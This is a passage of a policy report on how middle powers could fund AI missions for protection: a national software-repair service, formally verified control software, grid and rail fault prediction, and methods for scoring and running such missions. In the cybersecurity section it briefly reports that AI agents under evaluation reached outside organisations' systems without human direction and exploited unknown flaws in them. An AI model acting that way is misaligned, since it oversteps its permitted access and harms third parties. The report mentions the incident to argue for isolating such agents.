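Officials have linked only the NSA's outage to flaws that AI helped to find. In October, governments called for urgent updates to PHP, a programming language used by websites around the world, after AI helped to uncover serious flaws in it. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems did "not come back up" after these updates, and that this had happened at the NSA. His account is compatible with the agency's, because installing updates is a normal part of maintenance.

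The link between AI and the other outages is speculative. Microsoft said that AI had not caused its failure, but didn't explain what the summer's network fix was for. The companies and the government found no evidence of a cyberattack or of any connection between the outages. The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes security specialists who suspect hurried repairs. One said that emergency repairs now reach core systems within hours, often without full testing. This is plausible given that Microsoft dealt with more than 1,200 flaws in November, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier. But large organisations had outages before AI could find flaws, and nobody has yet shown that AI has made them more frequent.

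An operator has to weigh the risk that an untested repair will cause an outage against the risk of an attack while the repair is being tested. In an invented example, installing the repair today carries a 10 per cent chance of an outage costing £2 million, and two weeks of testing would cut that chance to 1 per cent. Each week without the repair carries a 0.4 per cent chance of an attack costing £20 million.

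| Choice | Expected cost of outage | Expected cost of attack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install today | £200,000 | £0 | £200,000 |
| Test for two weeks | £20,000 | £160,000 | £180,000 |
| Test for two weeks, with attacks twice as likely | £20,000 | £320,000 | £340,000 |
| Test for two days, with attacks twice as likely | £20,000 | £46,000 | £66,000 |

At first, the operator does slightly better to test the repair before installing it. If AI makes attacks twice as likely, the operator does better to install it today and accept the risk of an outage. But an operator that can do the same testing in two days doesn't face this dilemma. A government could help by paying for laboratories with copies of common pumps, scanners and signalling equipment, where engineers can try each repair before anyone installs it in a working plant. Operators can also install a repair on a few machines first and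 keep the old version ready in case something breaks.

### Three possible missions

Each mission below deals with a different part of the problem. The deployment shares in the table are rough judgements, because nobody seems to have measured them.

| Mission | Customer | Likely deployment share | Dual-use risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| National repair service for critical open-source software | National cybersecurity agency and infrastructure operators | High where updates are automatic, perhaps under half for built-in software after two years | Moderate to high |
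| Mathematically verified software for control systems | Equipment makers and the operators who buy from them | Very low at first, then rising as operators replace equipment | Low |
| AI that predicts and isolates grid or rail faults | Grid companies and the owner of the railway network | High if one body runs the network | Low for prediction, higher for automatic switching |

#### A national repair service

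A repair service would employ engineers to fix flaws in the open-source software that the country's infrastructure uses. They would confirm each flaw, draft a fix with AI, test it on copies of real equipment and offer it to the software's maintainers. They would also adapt fixes for the old versions that many utilities still run. A suitable target for 2030 would be to have fixes for nine in ten serious flaws installed in hospitals and utilities within 90 days of confirmation. Because the 90 days would include installation, the operators would have to commit to the deadline at the start.

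HM Treasury's October package funds a National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre to find weaknesses and a National Cyber Shield for cyber defences, according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026). Galbraith (2026) argues in *UK's £130M cybersecurity push faces a readiness problem* that the programmes' success depends on execution as well as technology. If the centre finds weaknesses faster than anyone can fix them, it will mainly add to the backlog of repairs.

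A national service should avoid work that AI companies already do. OpenAI's Patch the Planet project, launched in June 2026, covers 19 major programs, including Linux and Python. A government would probably add more by looking after lesser-known programs, old versions and the software inside medical or industrial devices. This need not be too expensive. After its contest, DARPA paid the finalists $830,000 for work that uncovered 83 flaws in more than 30 widely used programs, an average of $10,000 per flaw. That figure excludes the time of maintainers and operators, which is scarcer than money.

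The main danger is that a thief or a hostile state could steal the service's list of unrepaired flaws. Releasing a repair also creates a risk, because attackers can study it to find the flaw and then target those who haven't installed it. Google reported in November that attackers were already using AI for this. A repair, like an AI flaw finder, can therefore do more harm than good if too few defenders use it. The service can reduce the risk by keeping its AI tools private and warning infrastructure operators before it publishes a repair.

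A cybersecurity mission would also have to keep its AI agents from reaching outside systems. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating turned to other organisations' systems without human direction and exploited previously unknown flaws in them. A government's agents should therefore work on copies of software that are not connected to the internet.

#### Verified software for control systems

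Testing can show that a program works on the inputs tried, but it can't cover every input. A program that reads a single 64-bit number has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion a second would take nearly 600 years. With formal verification, engineers write down exactly what the program must do, then prove mathematically that it does so for every input. For a water pump, one rule might be that the motor never runs while the inlet valve is closed.

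Engineers have proved parts of real systems correct. Line 14 of the Paris Métro, which opened in 1998, runs driverless trains, and the makers of its control software proved a large part of it correct. In a DARPA programme that began in 2012, researchers rebuilt an unmanned helicopter's software with verified parts. Professional hackers who were given access to one part of it could not take over the flight controls. But a proof covers only what the engineers wrote down, so it doesn't protect against a forgotten rule, a broken sensor or a stolen password.

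The main obstacle to formally verifying software has been the labor it takes. The proof for seL4, an operating system kernel with fewer than 10,000 lines of code, took about 20 person-years. AI could greatly reduce this labor, because a language model can write a long proof and a small, trusted program can check every step. A mistake by the model would waste time but wouldn't produce a false guarantee. People still have to decide what the software should do, which may become the slowest part.

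The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds work on such methods through its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme. The original plan included specialised AI systems that would use ARIA's mathematical tools. *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that leading AI models had improved faster than expected, so ARIA would drop the specialised systems and build a broader set of tools instead. This is a good example of a funder avoiding work that would happen without its money, since AI companies were going to build capable models anyway.

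The programme has since moved towards practical use, and its first director, David Dalrymple, has handed over to Nora Ammann. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, in which Ammann sets out the revised plan, names cybersecurity and microelectronics as the likely first applications. ARIA is still accepting proposals and reviews them every quarter, but it expects to fund only a few projects and may choose none in a given round.

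Safeguarded AI is a research programme, not yet a mission, because it has no dated target for protecting a particular system and no utility has promised to use the results. A government could build a mission on it by choosing one kind of equipment, such as the controllers in water pumping stations, and requiring proof by 2031 that it follows a few safety rules. Deployment would be slow. If controllers last 20 years, operators replace about 5 per cent of them each year, so only a quarter would be verified by 2036 even if every new one were verified from 2031. Replacing the most dangerous ones first would bring much of the benefit sooner.

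Attackers would gain little from this mission. A failed proof can point to a flaw, but only to someone who already has the code, and general AI tools can find flaws with less effort. Verification also helps against flaws that nobody has discovered, so defenders don't have to find them before attackers do.

#### Predicting and isolating faults

Most power cuts and train delays have causes other than cyberattacks, such as transformers overheating, trees falling on lines and wear in the motors that move railway points. Prediction software learns the normal pattern of a machine's temperature, vibration or electric current and warns engineers when the pattern changes. Points motors, for example, often draw more current before they jam.

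Because faults are rare, even a good model produces many false alarms. Suppose a railway has 10,000 points motors and 100 will fail next month. A model that detects 80 per cent of the coming failures and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the healthy motors will raise 80 correct alarms and 495 false ones. Engineers would have to inspect about seven motors to find each real fault. If the model wrongly flagged only 1 per cent, they would have to inspect just over two. Better data on past failures may help more than a better algorithm. Each railway has had only a few failures of any one type, so railways in several countries could pool their data.

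Isolation limits the damage after a fault. When a tree brings down a line, automatic switches on either side cut off the damaged section and reroute power to other customers. The US Department of Energy reported in 2014 that such systems had reduced the number of customers affected by an outage by up to 45 per cent at five utilities. These systems didn't use modern AI, so a mission would need to show how much AI adds. AI might help with large cascades, such as the one that blacked out Spain and Portugal in April 2025, because they happen too fast for people to respond. But a mistaken automatic response could make a cascade worse, and operators can't rehearse on a live national grid.

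Infrastructure has the clearest customer of the three missions. A railway's owner can decide on its own to put sensors on the whole network, and every avoided breakdown saves it money. Much of this work would therefore probably happen without a mission. Companies already sell software that predicts breakdowns, so a government should first consider buying it, and reserve a mission for problems that no supplier has solved, such as stopping one failure from causing others.

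Predicting equipment failures gives attackers little beyond data on which equipment is weakest. Automatic switching is more dangerous, because anyone who took control of it could cut the power. In December 2015, attackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine by remote control, and engineers restored it within hours by working the switches by hand. An AI system that controls switches should therefore have fixed limits on how much it can disconnect at once, and the grid company should keep enough trained staff to run the network manually.

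## Choosing among candidate missions

A middle power will find more good missions in biosecurity, disaster prediction and infrastructure than it can afford. Suppose it has narrowed the list to four: local flood forecasting, early detection of pathogens, a repair service for critical software, and faster drug discovery. To choose among them, ministers need to estimate what each would achieve and judge how reliable each estimate is.

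### The criteria

Seven criteria cover most of what ministers need to know.

| Criterion | Question | Where to look for an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the harm | How much does the country lose to this harm in an average year? | Records of past losses, or a probability multiplied by a loss if the event is rare |
| Chance of technical success | How likely is the mission to meet its target? | Results of similar projects |
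| Additionality | How much of the result would come about anyway? | Published plans of companies and other governments |
| Net effect | Do defenders gain more than attackers? | The formula for N |
| National advantage | Does the country have data or institutions that others lack? | An inventory of datasets, laboratories and agencies |
| Named user | Who has agreed to use the result? | A signed commitment |
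| Cost | How much will it cost to build the tool and keep it running? | Prices of similar projects, raised to allow for overruns |

A mission's chance of success is easier to estimate in steps, and people who consider only the whole plan can easily guess too high. A detection mission might need cheaper sequencing, software that recognises unknown viruses, and enough trained laboratory staff. If each of these has an independent 80 per cent chance of working out, the mission's chance of success is 0.8³, or about 51 per cent.

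HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the British government's guide to assessing spending proposals, tells civil servants to correct for optimistic estimates by raising costs and timescales and lowering benefits by the average error in similar past projects. AI missions are too new to have such a record, so assessors would have to use the average errors from other research and computing projects.

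To estimate additionality, the assessor has to describe what would happen without the mission. HM Treasury calls this "business as usual" and requires officials to keep it on the shortlist as a benchmark. If a mission delivered a tool at the start of the Treasury's standard ten-year assessment period, and companies would otherwise have delivered the same tool five years later, additionality would be 0.5. For flood forecasting, additionality depends mostly on the local work, since Google and ECMWF already give away good global weather models.

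A country's advantages already affect the estimates of how likely a mission is to succeed and how hard it would be for others to duplicate, so they don't need a separate score. Japan's dense network of earthquake sensors, for example, raises both estimates for a Japanese warning mission. Giving Japan extra points for the sensors would count them twice.

A named user works best as a requirement for listing a mission. If no agency will sign a commitment to operate the tool and pay its running costs, the mission should be left off the list. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* notes that public buyers can give developers revenue they can borrow against and data from real use, so a committed agency may improve the tool as well as use it.

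### Spending £200 million

The remaining estimates combine into one score:

**score = p · a · N**

Here p is the chance of success, a is additionality and N is the net yearly benefit in millions of pounds. N is slightly broader than in the test for attackers and defenders. It includes ordinary benefits, such as treatments for arthritis, and it covers the tool's whole effect, because a now removes the part that would have happened anyway.

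With a budget of £200 million and invented figures, the four candidates score as follows.

| Mission | p | a | N (£m a year) | Score | Cost (£m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flood forecasting | 0.8 | 0.5 | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| Pathogen detection | 0.5 | 0.7 | 200 | 70 | 120 |
| Software repair | 0.6 | 0.3 | 120 | 21.6 | 80 |
| Drug discovery | 0.4 | 0.1 | 500 | 20 | 150 |

Drug discovery has by far the largest benefit but the lowest score, because companies would do most of the work without the mission. Funding it would also leave only £50 million, too little for any of the others, so only three pairs are affordable. The last column of the next table shows what happens if forecasting's additionality is 0.1 instead of 0.5, perhaps because a technology company is about to release a free local flood model.

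| Choice | Cost (£m) | Total score | Total if forecasting's additionality is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting and detection | 180 | 110 | 78 |
| Detection and repair | 200 | 91.6 | 91.6 |
| Forecasting and repair | 140 | 61.6 | 29.6 |
| Drug discovery alone | 150 | 20 | 20 |

Forecasting and detection are the best pair at first, but detection and repair overtake them if forecasting's additionality falls below 0.27, where its score equals the repair service's 21.6. HM Treasury calls such a figure a switching value and expects officials to calculate it for their preferred option. It is often more useful than the score, because ministers can judge whether additionality could plausibly be that low without agreeing on an exact figure.

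The choice of detection is much safer, because forecasting and repair would become the better pair only if detection's chance of success fell from 50 per cent to about 15 per cent. Assessors should therefore spend more time on what technology companies are planning for flood forecasts and less on refining the estimate for detection.

Delaying part of the decision may even be worthwhile. Suppose ministers think forecasting's additionality is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.1. Its average score is then 24, so they would narrowly choose it over repair. If they could learn the true figure first, they would choose forecasting if it scored 40 and repair if forecasting scored 8, for an average of 30.8. Ignoring the difference in cost, the information is worth £6.8 million a year, which would justify a few months of enquiries. Detection could start meanwhile, since it belongs in the best pair either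 way.

The scores are yearly but the costs are not, so the comparison is fair only if the missions' benefits start at about the same time and last equally long. A drug might take ten years to reach patients. HM Treasury discounts most future benefits by 3.5 per cent a year and effects on life and health by 1.5 per cent, so £100 million of benefit in ten years counts as about £71 million today, or £86 million if the benefit is better health.

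### Limits of the score

The Treasury would object to using the table to make the decision. Its guidance allows officials to use summary figures to compare ways of meeting the same objective, but not to compare proposals with different objectives. HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025 one year on* found that decision makers were still giving too much weight to the benefit-cost ratio, and stated that the department does not allocate money simply by ranking unlike projects by that ratio.

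The warning is fair, but a minister with £200 million and four proposals still has to compare them. All four are meant to reduce harm, but a life saved from a flood and a hospital protected from hackers can be compared on one scale only if someone has put a monetary value on each. The score is most useful for finding out which assumptions the choice depends on.

HM Treasury considers effects on national security generally impossible to value in money, and suggests asking how large such a benefit would have to be to change the decision. For the repair service to match forecasting's score of 40, its N would have to rise from £120 million to about £222 million, so ministers would have to believe that its unpriced security benefits were worth more than £100 million a year.

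**Rare catastrophes** are also hard to value this way. Suppose half of detection's £200 million comes from ordinary outbreaks and half from a 1 per cent yearly chance of a pandemic that would cost £500 billion, of which early detection would save 2 per cent. Nobody knows that yearly chance accurately. N would be £130 million if it were 0.3 per cent and £400 million if it were 3 per cent. HM Treasury warns that the usual ranges often fail to capture extreme events, citing a pandemic as an example. An average also gives a small loss every year the same weight as a ruinous loss once a century, although most people would pay extra to avoid ruin. Ministers should see the worst case beside the average.

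**Correlated failures** don't change the total score, but they make it more likely that the government ends up with nothing. If forecasting and detection fail independently, the chance that both fail is 0.2 × 0.5, or 10 per cent. If anything that stopped forecasting would also stop detection, the chance is 20 per cent. This could happen if, for instance, both missions relied on the same American AI model. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks. That month, the policy researcher Anton Leicht told the podcast host Reed that the episode had added to fears about how volatile American policy might be.

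**Invented precision** is easy to overlook once the figures are in a table. The repair service's score of 21.6 is the product of three guesses, so the decimal place is meaningless. Multiplication also compounds errors. If each guess is 25 per cent too high, the score is nearly twice what it should be.

**Lobbying** can affect every figure, because the people who know most about a mission usually want it to go ahead. Drug discovery has the largest N, so its score responds most to a change in additionality. A company that persuaded ministers to set additionality at 0.6 instead of 0.1 would raise the score from 20 to 120, enough for drug discovery to beat the best pair and take three-quarters of the budget. Lobbying can also decide which missions reach the list, because a drug company can afford lobbyists in the capital and the residents of a flood plain usually can't.

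### Whether to concentrate or spread the money

The government could also put all £200 million into detection. If additionality and benefit stayed the same, this would beat the best pair only if the extra £80 million raised the chance of success from 50 to about 79 per cent. That is a lot to expect, but spending sometimes has increasing returns, because many technologies get cheaper as people make more of them.

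In *Wright meets Markowitz*, Way, Lafond and colleagues (2018) combined Wright's law with Harry Markowitz's portfolio theory to study how this affects the choice between concentrating investment and spreading it. Wright's law, which began with a 1936 study of aeroplanes, holds that a technology's unit cost falls by a constant percentage each time the total number ever made doubles. Portfolio theory shows how investors can reduce risk by holding several assets. Unlike shares, technologies often improve because people buy them.

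In the model, the cost of a technology after a period of production is

**c₁ = c₀ × (z₀ / (z₀ + q))^α × shock**

where c₀ is the starting cost, z₀ the number already made, q the number made during the period and α the strength of learning. The shock is random good or bad luck. The planner divides a fixed total of production between two technologies so as to minimise the expected cost plus a penalty for uncertainty. The penalty grows with the planner's dislike of risk.

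Suppose two designs of pathogen detector each cost £1,000 per unit after the first 1,000 units, and each gets 20 per cent cheaper every time the total number produced doubles. If health services buy 6,000 more of one design, its unit cost falls to about £535. If they buy 3,000 more of each, both fall only to £640. Buying one design is cheaper on average, but it could leave the country with 6,000 units of the worse design.

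Way and colleagues found that planners who don't mind risk should choose a single technology, while very cautious ones should buy both. For planners in between, the best choice can change abruptly. In one case, technology A's cost fell by about 29 per cent per doubling, and B's costs were slightly less predictable. If the planner could only narrow B's rate of improvement to between about 38 and 39 per cent, they would know that the best split was roughly 80 to 20, but not which technology should get the larger share. In an ordinary portfolio of shares, a small error in the estimates causes only a small error in the split.

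They also find that spreading money across two technologies helps less when the same shock would hit both. For example, two detectors that rely on the same scarce chemical offer little protection against a shortage of it. A larger market, they find, strengthens the case for a technology that starts out expensive or risky but improves quickly, because more purchases bring its cost down. A single middle power may be too small a market to justify choosing such a technology, but several buying together might be large enough.

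The model covers only two technologies and treats them as perfect substitutes. It therefore applies better to a choice between competing detectors within one mission than to a choice between detectors and flood forecasts, which can't replace each other. It also assumes that costs fall with experience, which isn't true of every technology.

Funding several approaches to each mission, as argued earlier, makes sense while nobody knows which will work, because if one fails, another may succeed. Once two designs work and the remaining problem is price, it makes more sense to concentrate the orders. A government could fund three detector designs through trials, then buy mostly one and keep a small contract with a second supplier.

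### Ranges, outside reviewers and a reserve

An assessor can deal with false precision by giving every estimate as a range. The ranges below are also invented.

| Mission | p | a | N (£m a year) | Lowest to highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flood forecasting | 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.1 to 0.7 | 60 to 150 | 4 to 95 |
| Pathogen detection | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.5 to 0.9 | 130 to 400 | 20 to 252 |
| Software repair | 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.1 to 0.5 | −40 to 250 | −16 to 100 |
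| Drug discovery | 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.05 to 0.3 | 200 to 800 | 2 to 144 |

The ranges overlap so much that no mission is certain to beat another. But they somewhat exaggerate the uncertainty, because the guesses are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. A computer can draw each figure at random from its range thousands of times and count how often each pair wins. A pair that wins 90 per cent of the time is a reasonably safe choice. If a pair wins only 55 per cent of the time, the choice is close to a coin toss, and ministers may as well decide on other grounds.

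Only the repair service's range of scores includes negative values. Its N would be negative if attackers learned from the published repairs faster than operators installed them. A failed mission also counts as harmless in the score, which may be wrong here, because a service that closed could leave behind its list of flaws for somebody to steal. Before funding this mission, ministers should ask what would keep N above zero.

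Outside reviewers can reduce the influence of lobbying, provided the government doesn't choose them all from the field that would receive the money. A panel for these four missions might include a hospital manager, a flood engineer, a security specialist who has tested defences, and an economist with no stake in any of them. Each should write down an estimated range before seeing the sponsors' figures or the other reviewers' answers, because people tend to move towards the first number they hear. The government should then publish the ranges along with the reviewers' financial interests. If it keeps the estimates and compares them with the results, it will eventually have its own record of how optimistic estimates for AI missions tend to be.

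Forecasting and detection cost £180 million, which leaves a small reserve of £20 million that would be gone if both missions ran 11 per cent over budget. Detection and repair would use the whole £200 million from the start, which is a further reason to prefer the first pair when the scores are close. HM Treasury generally advises departments to estimate likely overruns and use that figure to judge how large a reserve they may need, rather than give money for overruns directly to individual projects. The reserve could pay for a second detector design if the first failed, or for a new supplier if a foreign company withdrew its model.

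### Should growth, adoption or sovereignty come first?

Many people who advise middle powers argue that a country with limited money should aim first to become richer, adopt AI faster or depend less on the United States and China.

Leicht and Ball (2026) argue in *The Race Worth Winning* that middle powers won't build the strongest AI models but can lead in adapting them to their own governments and economies. According to their summary, published by the Foundation for American Innovation, countries would need dependable access to imported models and public services that can change how they work. They would also need a place in the AI economy valuable enough to sustain tax revenue, and ways to support citizens as income shifts from wages to capital and to the countries that build AI. The argument is serious because a government with shrinking revenue will struggle to pay for flood warnings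 and other services.

*Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race*, a guest commentary for the British defence research institute RUSI, makes a similar case for the UK and Canada. It argues that a model close to the best is good enough for most purposes if people use it widely, so the two countries should buy, test and set standards for AI together. Its examples include farming, shipbuilding, health care and a large military programme. It treats safety as a condition of adoption, since people won't accept systems they don't trust.

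Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) defines sovereignty as a country's ability to influence, develop and use AI in line with its national interests. Chatham House considers complete independence impossible and describes four more realistic routes. A country can specialise in one part of the supply chain, align with a superpower, share resources with other countries, or hedge by using several suppliers. Chatham House advises countries that specialise to look for existing strengths that could give them global leverage, then concentrate on one or two areas.

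Protective missions can serve all of these aims. Flood forecasting is a form of adoption, in which a disaster agency learns to use models that mostly come from elsewhere. Software repair makes it safer for a hospital to connect AI to its records. If the UK and Canada bought pathogen detectors together, as the RUSI commentary proposes for AI in general, they would create a larger market and bring costs down.

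Growth and protection can overlap in medicine too. Leicht told Reed that even if AI designs new cures, someone still has to test them and build the factories to make them, and that middle powers could become valuable by doing this work. A country that can start a clinical trial within days and produce vaccines at scale would have a strong position in the drug industry and better protection in a pandemic.

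Sovereignty matters for some protective tools because of the data they hold. A repair service keeps a list of weaknesses in the country's infrastructure, and a detection network may hold patients' genetic data. Chatham House reports growing concern about the CLOUD Act, a US law that lets authorities compel American companies to hand over data stored abroad. A government might reasonably pay more to keep such records on computers it controls.

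The aims conflict most sharply over who should have the technology. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing computer chips, and Chatham House says this gives the Netherlands bargaining power. A pathogen detector, by contrast, does the most good when every country has one, so a government that restricted sales to gain influence would weaken its own protection against outbreaks that start abroad.

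Sovereignty can also make a protective tool worse. If the best model for repairing software is American, using a weaker domestic one would leave more flaws unfixed. Using the American model would deepen the country's dependence, though the country could keep a second supplier ready. Missions also compete for engineers, since one who spends a week adapting a language model for the tax office can't spend that week on flood forecasts.

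The scoring method doesn't favour protection when these aims compete. Suppose a robot mission had a 60 per cent chance of success, additionality of 0.2 and a net yearly benefit of £600 million from higher productivity. It would score 72, slightly more than pathogen detection. If additionality were 0.1, it would score only 36, and this lower estimate may well be more accurate because companies have good commercial reasons to build robots. The jobs that a mission's spending creates shouldn't decide the choice. HM Treasury tells officials not to count the general boost from public spending as a benefit, because almost any project provides it.

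The objection is convincing about where most of a middle power's AI budget should go, but less so as a reason to leave out protective missions, which need only a small part of that budget. The £200 million in the example is a tenth of what the UK has set aside for its AI plan from 2026 to 2030, and spending it on independence at the frontier would make almost no difference. Leicht estimated in the interview with Reed that a group of allied countries would need about $500 billion over four years to build a competitive model of their own, and thought they probably wouldn't do it.

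The case for funding adoption is stronger where public services are weak. If a disaster agency can't run modern software or keep the staff to maintain it, the agency won't be able to use what a forecasting mission produces, and the government should fix that problem first.

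## Running a mission and keeping it protective

Once ministers have chosen a mission, they need to recruit people to work on it, most of whom already have research of their own. It is easy to pay a hydrologist to go on studying rivers, but harder to persuade a cancer geneticist to look for unknown viruses in sewage. A study of American medical research gives some idea of how much it costs to get researchers to change subjects.

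### What it costs to redirect researchers

*The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) measures what it costs scientists to change topic by comparing two kinds of NIH grant competition. In open competitions, scientists can propose almost any medical research, while targeted calls set money aside for topics that NIH staff have chosen. If changing topic cost nothing, scientists would move to whichever competition paid better until both paid the same on average, so a lasting gap measures that cost.

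To measure how far a scientist would have to move, Myers used software that the PubMed database uses to find related medical articles. It scores two texts by the topics they share:

**similarity = sum over all topics of (λ₁ × λ₂ ÷ f)**

Here λ₁ and λ₂ rise with the number of times the topic appears in each text, and f is how common the topic is in general. A shared topic that is 100 times rarer adds 100 times as much to the score, so two papers about Zika are probably closer than two papers that both mention mice.

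Myers compared scientists' earlier publications with the targeted calls, across more than 20 million pairs of scientists and calls. The scientist applied in only about one pair in 1,800. Similarity to past work affected the decision to apply far more than money did. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top percentile for similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

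The main result is that a scientist would want about four times as much expected funding to accept a project one standard deviation less similar to their earlier work. That is a small change in topic. For a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys, it is roughly the difference between testing a dengue vaccine in monkeys next and testing a vaccine against the monkey relative of HIV. Moving from vaccines to wastewater sensors would presumably take much more funding.

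Expected funding is the size of the grant multiplied by the chance of winning it, so a government can increase it by raising the chance instead of the grant. A scientist with a one in ten chance of winning £500,000 has an expected £50,000. Raising the chance to four in ten increases that to £200,000, as would raising the grant to £2 million.

Myers also estimated how much winning a grant added to scientists' output, and concluded that more productive applicants may more than make up for the added cost of targeted research. The raw averages are consistent with this. Applicants to targeted calls and open competitions had published about the same number of papers as first or last author beforehand (17.3 and 17.5), but afterwards applicants to targeted calls published more (10.3, compared with 9.0). These averages include applicants who didn't win grants, and the number of papers is only a rough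 measure of whether anyone is better protected.

The fourfold figure could be too high for an AI mission. NIH staff told Myers that they often use targeted calls to fill gaps in the research they fund, so some of the premium may have compensated scientists for an unattractive topic rather than for switching. Lobbying for particular diseases could have made the figure too low, since it tends to favour topics with good scientific prospects. The data also come mostly from the early 2000s and from a field where a single piece of equipment often costs more than $100,000. An engineer who switches from robots to floods can keep the same processors, and AI has probably made it quicker to learn a new subject. But the engineer still has to learn how rivers behave and get to know the people who issue warnings.

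The cheapest response is to recruit people who already work on similar problems, and a broad call for proposals increases the number who qualify. After the Zika outbreak of 2016, Congress asked for research on the virus, but the NIH included its request for a vaccine in a wider call for countermeasures against many pathogens, so a researcher studying a related virus could apply without changing their work much.

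Younger researchers may also be easier to move into a new field, because they have less invested in one topic. The NIH has a grant for early-career scientists that requires a new direction and forbids preliminary data, so applicants who have already started the work have no advantage. For established scientists, the Good Science Project's *A Top Scientist's Ideas as to NIH* proposes large "field-shift" grants, arguing that the existing $40,000 awards are too small to attract someone who runs a million-dollar research portfolio.

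Building a field takes longer than moving a few people into it. In their review of the evidence on scientific grants, the economists Azoulay and Li describe how the NIH set up a review committee for genetics in 1958. Its members also organised conferences and helped define the new field's standards, and applications grew about tenfold in 20 years. Azoulay and Li advise that funders who can't make such a commitment should support existing fields. A middle power with a 2030 deadline therefore has good reason to prefer missions for which it already has the people.

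### Getting the results used

Even if its researchers succeed, a mission may have no means of spreading what they develop. The OECD found that most missions rely on existing funding schemes, chiefly research grants, and that few include anything to help a new tool reach many users. Which other policy instrument a mission needs depends on the stage at which its tool is likely to stall.

**Advance purchase commitments** help when a company could make a product but fears nobody will buy it at a price that covers the investment. Suppose a factory for pathogen detectors costs £30 million and each detector then costs £500 to make. Once the factory exists, hospitals can bargain the price down to just above £500, and the company never recovers its £30 million. A company that expects this won't build the factory. A government could promise in advance to pay £1,200 each for the first 50,000 detectors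 that pass a test, provided the company sells later ones for no more than £600. Those 50,000 would bring in £35 million more than they cost to make, and the government would pay nothing if no detector passed.

The best-studied example is a commitment for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that was killing hundreds of thousands of young children a year, mostly in poor countries. In 2009 five governments and the Gates Foundation put up $1.5 billion, including $1.32 billion from Italy, the UK and Canada. Manufacturers received about $7 a dose for roughly the first fifth of the doses they promised, and agreed to supply the rest for at most $3.50.

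By 2020, when the economists Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder reviewed the scheme, it had helped to vaccinate more than 150 million children and saved an estimated 700,000 lives. Coverage in the eligible countries caught up with the world average almost five years faster than it did for rotavirus vaccine, which had no such commitment, though a single comparison can't show how much of that difference the commitment caused. Two of the scheme's vaccines were already close to market when it began, and critics such as Médecins Sans Frontières argued that it overpaid their makers. The case is therefore decent evidence that a commitment can get a nearly finished product made and delivered sooner, but weak evidence that it can bring about an invention.

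Governments can also commit to paying for benefits instead of units sold. The Good Science Project's *The Case for Pull Funding at the National Institutes of Health* proposes paying whoever finds a new use for a generic drug. The payment would follow regulatory approval of that use and depend on the use's expected effect on health. Companies seldom fund trials of new uses for generic drugs because competitors can sell the same drug. The proposal is untested but could suit antivirals. Under either kind of commitment, developers must raise money before they earn any, so small firms and universities may need grants as well.

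Public procurement is simpler when a product already exists or the buyer can describe exactly what it wants. Azoulay and Li think research contracts work best with a clear deliverable and one large customer, who can impose penalties if the supplier fails. A disaster agency that needs hourly river forecasts for 400 named places fits that description well, while a health ministry's goal of "better preparedness" is too vague to be a deliverable.

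The OECD reports that procurement rules in many countries require missions to use open calls for proposals, which makes it difficult to commission one missing piece of work, such as an adapter between the forecasting model and the alert system. France has given its Acceleration Strategies, which answer to the prime minister, more freedom to fund work directly. Direct funding saves time but makes favouritism easier, so the government should publish each direct award and the reason for it.

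**Required standards** can help when people can afford a product but have little reason to install it, or when products don't work together. A landlord pays for cleaner air while the tenants get most of the benefit, so a building regulation may achieve more than a research subsidy. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act will normally require makers of connected products to supply security updates for at least five years, which should help hospitals that now depend on abandoned software. A standard set too early can lock in a poor design, but a regulator can reduce that risk by specifying the result, such as the smallest amount of virus that a detector must find, and leaving the method to the manufacturer.

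**Shared data and computing time** help capable teams that lack them. ERA5 provided shared data for weather models, and OpenBind is trying to do the same for drugs. Mission managers can also allocate computing time in blocks, so a government that grants processor hours for six months at a time can attach conditions to the next block, including a safety review, and withhold it if the work becomes dangerous.

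A mission may need several of these levers in sequence. A detector project might start with shared samples and computing time, move on to a purchase commitment when two designs work, and end with a rule that every regional hospital must be able to run the test. A different ministry usually controls each step. Norway's Pilot-E programme deals with this by combining several agencies' funding schemes, so that a company can go from research to market without applying again at each stage.

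### Safeguards, from funding to release

Tools that spread quickly to defenders can also reach attackers quickly. Four safeguards, applied in order, give a government several chances to notice a danger in time to act.

The first is a dual-use review before funding. For a mission with an offence mark, reviewers would work through the earlier test's five questions about harm, access and speed, then approve, change or refuse the project. Changing it is often the most useful choice, because a plan is easy to alter. For instance, a pathogen detection team needs a model that recognises a new virus, but may not need one that predicts which mutations would help the virus spread. Flood forecasting could skip the full review, leaving reviewers more time for difficult cases.

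Bird flu research shows why a review at the end of a project is not enough. By late 2011, two research teams had altered the H5N1 virus so that it could pass through the air between ferrets. A US advisory board then asked them to omit from their papers the details others would need to repeat the work. After the teams revised the papers, the board dropped its objection, and journals published both in 2012. The altered virus already existed when the board made its request, and the board could advise only on what to publish. In March 2012, the US government introduced a policy for reviewing such projects during the funding process.

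A second review, before release, is still necessary because research produces surprises and the world changes while a project runs. A flaw finder that looked no better than its competitors in 2026 might be far ahead of them by 2029. Reviewers can now test the actual tool, for example by paying an outside team to spend two weeks trying to misuse it. They can also judge each part of a release separately, since the trained model or its list of unrepaired flaws may be harmful even if a paper on how the tool works is not.

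The second review adds most if different people carry it out. If each review has an independent 70 per cent chance of catching a serious problem, the chance that both miss it is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 per cent. If the same people carry out both reviews with the same blind spots, that chance could be close to 30 per cent.

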